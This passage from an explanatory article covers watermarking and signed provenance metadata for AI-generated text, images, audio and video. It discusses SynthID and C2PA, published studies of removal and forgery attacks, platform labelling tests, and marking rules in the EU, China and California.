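Some people criticised the announcement because they thought a watermark necessarily makes writing worse by influencing word choice. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises experts' replies to the news outlet Euractiv. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the marking code, said that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the code exempts anything under 200 tokens. Her co-chair, Dino Pedreschi, agreed, and a Commission spokesperson also rejected the criticism.

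The critics have a point about green lists, which change the average probabilities. But they have no reason to expect worse words in a single answer from SynthID-Text in its undistorted form, because it only replaces the source of randomness that a model without a watermark would use for the same choices.

Bontcheva's reply is a little puzzling because the mathematical guarantee holds for texts of any length. Short texts mainly make detection harder. She may mean that a provider would have to distort a short text to make its watermark detectable, which would be a good reason for the exemption.

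The guarantee does not cover variety between answers, and there is little published evidence on style. Anthropic reports that internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but its announcement gives no figures. Google's raters judged explanations rather than fiction or poetry. A blind comparison of watermarked and unwatermarked stories, including many answers to the same prompt, would help show whether the watermark affects style or variety.

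### What other companies do

OpenAI had a watermark years before the law required one. Goldwasser writes in *Watermarking Notes* that OpenAI implemented Aaronson's scheme, but Aaronson says in *Theory and AI Alignment* that the company never deployed it. One of its worries was that customers would dislike watermarking and switch to a competitor. A shared legal requirement reduces that risk because the main competitors must mark their text too.

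In August 2026, OpenAI's marking work still focused on images and audio rather than text, Axios reported. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have committed to marking plain text as signatories of the marking code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, Anthropic's emphasis on text set it apart from rivals at the time. Google was already marking Gemini's text, but Aaronson complained in late 2025 that the company had been "stingy" with access to its detector. Many of his university colleagues had asked him for a way to tell whether students were using AI.

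Outsiders without a company's key can try to check its watermarking claim by looking for statistical traces in the model's answers. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial model, explains two ways such a test can mislead. A model's ordinary preference for certain words can look like a watermark, and repeated context masking can switch the watermark off in exactly the text being tested. A regulator would learn more by asking the company for the detector and trying it on fresh output.

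### What theory rules out

Christ, Gunn and Zamir proved in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) that a watermark can be far better hidden than SynthID-Text's. In their scheme, nobody without the key can efficiently tell the marked model from the original, however many questions they ask. The software starts each answer with ordinary random draws, then uses that opening and the key to seed the rest. Answers therefore don't share the fixed biases that made "grey" too common in the example above.

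The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The text must also contain enough uncertainty for the mark to build up, so the scheme can't mark a short or predictable answer. The proof of secrecy doesn't cover rewritten text, so a mark that nobody can notice may still be easy to damage.

Zhang and colleagues addressed that question in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023). They call a watermark "strong" if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without seriously reducing the quality of the text. They proved that no watermark can be strong under two assumptions, even if the attacker knows neither the key nor the scheme:

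- The attacker can judge whether a text is still a good answer to the original request.
- The attacker can make changes that often keep the quality, and enough such changes can lead from one good answer to practically any other.

Both assumptions are plausible for essays and articles, which have a vast number of good versions. The first may fail for specialist work that the attacker can't judge. The second fails when a question has only one good answer, but then the text can't carry a watermark either. Better language models make both assumptions easier to satisfy, since they can do the judging and the rewriting.

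Watermarks can still be useful despite the theorem. It shows that a determined attacker can remove one, though not necessarily quickly or easily, and most people who paste a chatbot's answer into an email aren't trying to. The theorem does conflict with any reading of "robust" in the AI Act that would require a text watermark to survive every attack. But the Act requires robustness only as far as is technically feasible, which leaves room for watermarks that survive only ordinary editing.

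### Paraphrase and forgery

Experiments with green-list watermarks suggest that rewriting weakens the mark gradually. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues could still detect the mark after thorough human paraphrasing, but needed about 800 tokens on average at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. A long report may therefore stay identifiable after a rewrite that would hide the origin of a short essay. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing by a language model also weakens SynthID-Text. Aaronson regards translation as another weakness and hopes researchers can find ways to mark the ideas instead of the words.

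Forgery could do more harm to innocent people than removal, because it puts a company's mark on text that its model didn't generate. Someone could use a forged mark to discredit a genuine statement or make a student's own essay look like a chatbot's. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev reported in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that an attacker could forge and remove leading green-list marks for under $50, with an average success rate of over 80 per cent. Their figures don't apply directly to SynthID-Text, which changes the probabilities differently, but Dathathri and colleagues also list forgery as one of its limitations.

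The false positive calculations above do not account for forgery. A z score of 4.24 makes chance an unlikely explanation for the pattern, but a successful forgery would produce the same score. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) proposes combining different watermarks to detect tampering as well. Until such methods are in use, a university or court needs other evidence, such as earlier drafts or the author's ability to explain the text, before it treats a detected mark as proof.

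## Signed metadata and watermarks on images, audio and video

Unlike copied text, an image file can carry signed metadata as well as a watermark. When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture, for example, OpenAI's software puts a SynthID watermark in the pixels and a signed C2PA record in the file before they can download it. The watermark has to go in first because it changes the pixels, and the signed record covers the finished file.

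### How the signed record works

C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that writes the standard. Its technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, uses the word "manifest" for the record. Software builds one in five steps:

1. It writes assertions, which are separate statements about the file. For the flood picture, one would be that an AI model created it.
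2. It computes a hash of the file, leaving out the space for the manifest itself, and stores the hash as another assertion. This "hard binding" ties the manifest to one exact file.
3. It lists the assertions, each with its own hash, in a claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key that only the signer holds.
5. It embeds the assertions, claim and signature in the file, along with the signer's certificate.

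A checking tool recalculates the hashes and tests the signature. If someone retouches the picture, the file no longer matches its hash. If someone rewrites an assertion to say that a camera took the picture, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and changing the claim to match would invalidate the signature.

A forger could still discard the manifest and sign a new one with their own key, so the tool also has to check whose key it is. A certificate links a key to a name, and a certificate authority vouches for the link. The tool follows the chain from the signer's certificate through the issuing authorities until it reaches one on the C2PA Trust List. The coalition introduced an official list in January 2024, according to C2PA (2025), but an interim list remained in use until the group froze it on 1 January 2026. Certificates expire, so the signer can also get a timestamp from an independent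 authority. As the Content Authenticity Initiative explains, this lets a tool confirm years later that the certificate was valid when the file was signed.

If all this works, a check identifies a file's origin precisely. A sample result in OpenAI's developer guide gives the issuer, the model and the time of creation to the second. When someone edits a picture in software that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest and keeps the old one, so the file carries a record of its history.

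A valid signature proves that the signed material hasn't changed and that the holder of a particular key signed it, but not that its statements are true. A camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene, and a dishonest company can sign a false assertion. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that the record's value depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer. They also consider conventional offline cameras too insecure for high-confidence results, and want manufacturers to protect the signing process inside the device's hardware.

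### How a network learns to hide a mark

SynthID for images has little in common with the text version. Google DeepMind's engineers add the mark to a finished picture, so it works with any image generator. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two neural networks that learn together. The encoder f takes a picture x and makes a nearly identical copy that contains the mark. The decoder g examines a picture and estimates whether the mark is there. During training, software applies a random edit t, such as a crop or a brightness change, before the decoder sees the picture. The two networks learn to minimise the average of:

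ℓ(g(t(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(t(x)), −1)

subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

The first term penalises the decoder for missing a mark, and the second penalises it for detecting one in an unmarked picture. The condition keeps the visible difference d between the original and the copy below a limit ε. Raising ε makes the mark more robust but easier to see. The encoder learns the pattern in training, putting the signal where it survives editing and people don't notice it. This is hard in a logo or a nearly uniform picture.

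The watermark can also carry a payload, a short string of bits that might identify the company or the model. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, can hold 136 bits.

Google can decide whether a picture is watermarked by comparing the decoder's score with the scores of pictures known to be unmarked. If k of n unmarked pictures score at least as high, the p-value is (1 + k)/(n + 1). With 9,999 comparison pictures, the lowest possible p-value is one in 10,000, so Google would need about a million unmarked pictures to claim a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

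### Google's own robustness test

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O and several published watermarking schemes on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday edit. They set each detector to flag 0.1 per cent of unmarked pictures, averaged over the harshest edits.

| Scheme | Marks found after edits of random strength | After the harshest edits | After the harshest combinations of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
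| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.72% | 98% |
| WAM | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 89% | 77% | 31% |
| StegaStamp | 72% | 67% | 27% |

These results are impressive, but Google chose the edits and had trained its own networks to withstand a wide range of them, while the rivals' developers had prepared for different sets of edits. At the test's false positive rate, a platform that checked a million unmarked photographs a day would wrongly flag about 1,000.

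Edits damage the 136-bit payload more easily than the mark itself. After random edits, the decoder read 99.59 per cent of bits correctly. If errors were independent, it would read all 136 correctly in only 57 per cent of pictures. The real share is probably higher, because errors are likely to cluster in the worst-damaged pictures. A developer can also repeat information within the payload to correct errors. After the harshest combinations of edits, the decoder still found 98 per cent of the marks but got about 14 of the 136 bits wrong on average. It may therefore detect a SynthID mark in a badly damaged picture without identifying whose it is.

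### Sound and moving pictures

A detector can combine weak evidence from a video's many frames. But a video may be only partly synthetic, for example if someone has added a cloned voice to real footage. Checking the frames would then find nothing, though checking the sound might. Gowal and colleagues list marks that cover only part of a video as unfinished work.

Audio and video are easier to mark than images in one respect, because software can generate and mark them largely in parallel, whereas an image has to be complete before the encoder can start. The C2PA format also lets a signer hash a video in blocks, so a player can check the first part before downloading the whole file.

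Google had used SynthID to mark more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. The published robustness figures cover still images, so the test above doesn't show how well SynthID's video marks survive the heavy compression most platforms apply, or how its audio mark performs.

### Why a file needs both layers

OpenAI began using C2PA metadata in 2024. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that an upload, a format change or a screenshot can remove this metadata. OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to its images on 19 May 2026 and to supported audio on 31 July. On 5 October, it announced that it was extending its marking to text in the EU.

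A screenshot of the flood picture is a new file with no manifest. The watermark probably survives, so someone who receives the screenshot can learn that OpenAI's tools were involved, but not everything the manifest recorded. OpenAI's checker reports the manifest and the watermark separately for images, but reports only the watermark for audio.

A watermark can also help recover the lost record. Its payload can hold an identifier that a checking tool uses to find a copy of the manifest in an online store. C2PA calls this a soft binding because it survives changes that would break the hash. Someone has to maintain the store for as long as people might want to check the picture, and Young and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how to run one.

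Only 20 of 60 modelled combinations of metadata, watermarks and fingerprints gave high confidence under realistic attacks, according to The Decoder. Those 20 required either a valid manifest that matched the content or a watermark that led to one. By this standard, a watermark alone is useful evidence but not enough for a firm public verdict.

Google and OpenAI both use SynthID, but EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, reports that each company's detector recognises only its own content. Meta has a separate system, Content Seal, and TikTok has another detector. The European code's February deadline for interoperability is meant to address this.

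### When people edit, remove or forge the mark

Ordinary edits can defeat a weaker mark. In July 2026, Reuters generated 40 pictures with Meta's Muse Image and checked them with Meta's new detector, which recognised all 40. After Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size, the detector missed 55 per cent, according to the report in GDN Online. With only 40 pictures, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 40 to 70 per cent. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may remove the signal.

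Deliberate removal is a harder test. A contest at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, invited teams to erase invisible watermarks without spoiling the pictures. The entry that came fifth out of 65, described in *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025), removed the watermarks from all 150 test images, so picture quality presumably decided the top places. The winners concluded in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) that determined attackers could defeat fundamentally different schemes, even with very limited information about them.

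*MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, August 2026) tested an attack on nine published watermarking schemes and reduced the average share of correctly read bits to 53 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The attack also removed the mark from all 20 SynthID images tested, according to checks with Gemini, and did little visible damage. These results weaken a possible defence of SynthID, that the contest's results came from research schemes such as StegaStamp, which did much worse in Google's own test.

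Twenty is a small sample, but if the true success rate were below 86 per cent, 20 successes in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The researchers had no access to the detector while preparing the attack, and their faster version took half a second per image. Gowal and colleagues had said that perfect security was impossible and that they aimed to make attacks expensive. If other teams can repeat this result, Google hasn't achieved that aim for images. The result doesn't contradict the 99.98 per cent figure, which measures how often the mark survives everyday edits, not deliberate attempts to erase it.

 

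In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Elsahar, Lacatusu and colleagues (2025) forged watermarks from several schemes that, like SynthID, mark finished images. Each forgery required only one watermarked image and no knowledge of the scheme. Someone who added a forged watermark to a genuine photograph of police violence could make a detector report the photograph as AI-generated. *Reject and Report* (2026) proposes a watermark that would expose such forgeries, but it is a research design.

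Linking the layers should help here too. If a copied mark leads to a different picture's manifest, a viewer who sees that picture's thumbnail will notice the mismatch. Google has explored a similar check that adds a fingerprint, so a picture must carry the right payload and match an entry in a database of generated images. False matches increase as the database grows.

Public detectors create a further problem because attackers can use them to check whether a change has worked. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company makes its detector public. European and Californian rules nevertheless require public detectors for images. Limiting the number of checks per user would slow attackers, but it would also hinder a newsroom with thousands of pictures to examine.

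### What happens on social media

Most people will never upload the flood picture to a detector, so they depend on the platform to read the marks and show a label. In a 2025 test summarised in *Platform Transparency Falters*, the Washington Post uploaded the same AI-generated video to eight platforms, and only YouTube disclosed its origin.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test that October. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos:

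| Platform | Share labelled in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved. Some failures began with the generator. Meta AI didn't appear to add C2PA metadata, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. It used an older metadata field from the news industry instead. IPTC, the body responsible for that field, reports that Instagram recognised some of these images, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, so a platform can label AI content correctly when the generator uses a format it reads.

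The March test came before OpenAI adopted SynthID and before the marking laws took effect, so current rates may be higher. But better watermarks won't help viewers if platforms don't check for them. In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, has since asked Meta to show the origin of media at scale.

### China and California

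China puts much more of this work on platforms. Its labelling measures and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. Under the standard, the lettering of a visible label on a picture must be at least 5 per cent as high as the picture's shortest side, which is 54 pixels on a picture measuring 1,920 by 1,080. A video must show a visible label for at least two seconds at the start.

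The hidden label goes in the file's metadata and records that the content is AI-generated, who produced it and a reference number. Platforms must look for this label. If they find it, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the uploader declares the use of AI, they label the content as possibly AI-generated. If they find only other traces of AI, they label it as suspected AI-generated content.

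The Chinese standard allows security information in the metadata but doesn't require a C2PA-style signature, and the measures only encourage watermarks. Anyone can edit unsigned metadata, so the system relies on platforms and on a ban on tampering. Users can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

California's SB 942 took effect on 2 August 2026, after AB 853 postponed it from January. It requires providers with more than a million monthly users to offer an optional visible label and to include a hidden disclosure in every image, video and audio file they generate. The hidden disclosure must convey the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable.

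| | European marking code | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Signed metadata and a watermark | Metadata; watermark encouraged | Required information; method left open |
| Who made it | Voluntary in the metadata | Required | Required, with system version |
| Detector | Free, with limited exceptions | Platforms check metadata | Free public tool from each provider |
| Duty on platforms | Encouraged to preserve metadata | Must check and label | Must preserve and show provenance data from 2027, under AB 853 |

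California requires more information than the European code but doesn't prescribe two layers. A C2PA manifest can hold all four items. A watermark would need to carry an identifier that leads to them, and the law allows a link to a permanent website.

Ten days after the law took effect, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS reported on 13 companies that appeared to meet the user threshold. Seven had no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one company's tool correctly identified every image from its own generator. At $5,000 per violation per day, one continuing violation would cost a company about $1.8 million a year, which is small for Google or Meta but could hurt a start-up.

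### People who choose unmarked models

The most common objection to these requirements is that someone who wants to deceive people will use a model that adds no marks. The European rules can't do much about models that people run at home. From 2027, AB 853 forbids hosting platforms from knowingly offering generators that don't add the required disclosures, but copies already on people's computers will still work.

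Supporters of marking reply that most AI images come from ordinary users of large services, so marking the output of those services still makes a large share of AI content identifiable. Both arguments can be right. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 photographs and 1,000 AI images, and 900 of the AI images come from services that add marks. If the platform reads the marks on 80 per cent of those 900 and labels them, it identifies 720. AI images then make up 280 of the 1,280 unlabelled pictures, or 22 per cent, down from 50 per cent before labelling.

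Suppose that 50 of the AI images are deliberate fakes, all from unmarked models. They make up 2.5 per cent of all the pictures but 3.9 per cent of the unlabelled ones, because labelling has removed a lot of harmless AI art from that group and none of the fakes. If 20 of the 50 had carried a readable mark, the share among unlabelled pictures would have been 2.3 per cent, slightly below the original 2.5 per cent. How much labelling helps against deception therefore depends on how many deceivers are careless enough to use a mainstream service, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of that.

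Viewers may also trust unlabelled pictures more once they get used to seeing labels. Psychologists have found that when some false news headlines carry warnings, people tend to believe the false ones without warnings more readily. OpenAI's checker avoids encouraging the same mistake because it doesn't report that a picture came from somewhere else when it finds no signal. Social media feeds don't explain what a missing label means, so viewers can't tell whether the picture is genuine, the mark was lost or the platform never checked.

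Detectors that look for statistical traces of AI can identify some unmarked content. Nvidia released one for video in the summer of 2026, but EBU Spotlight had mixed results with the demonstration version. Young and colleagues put more weight on signing genuine material, so that a news agency can show where its photographs came from. Signing doesn't depend on deceivers cooperating, but it requires secure cameras and software, and a witness who films an attack with an old phone may have neither. If viewers come to expect a signature, they may dismiss that person's footage as fake.
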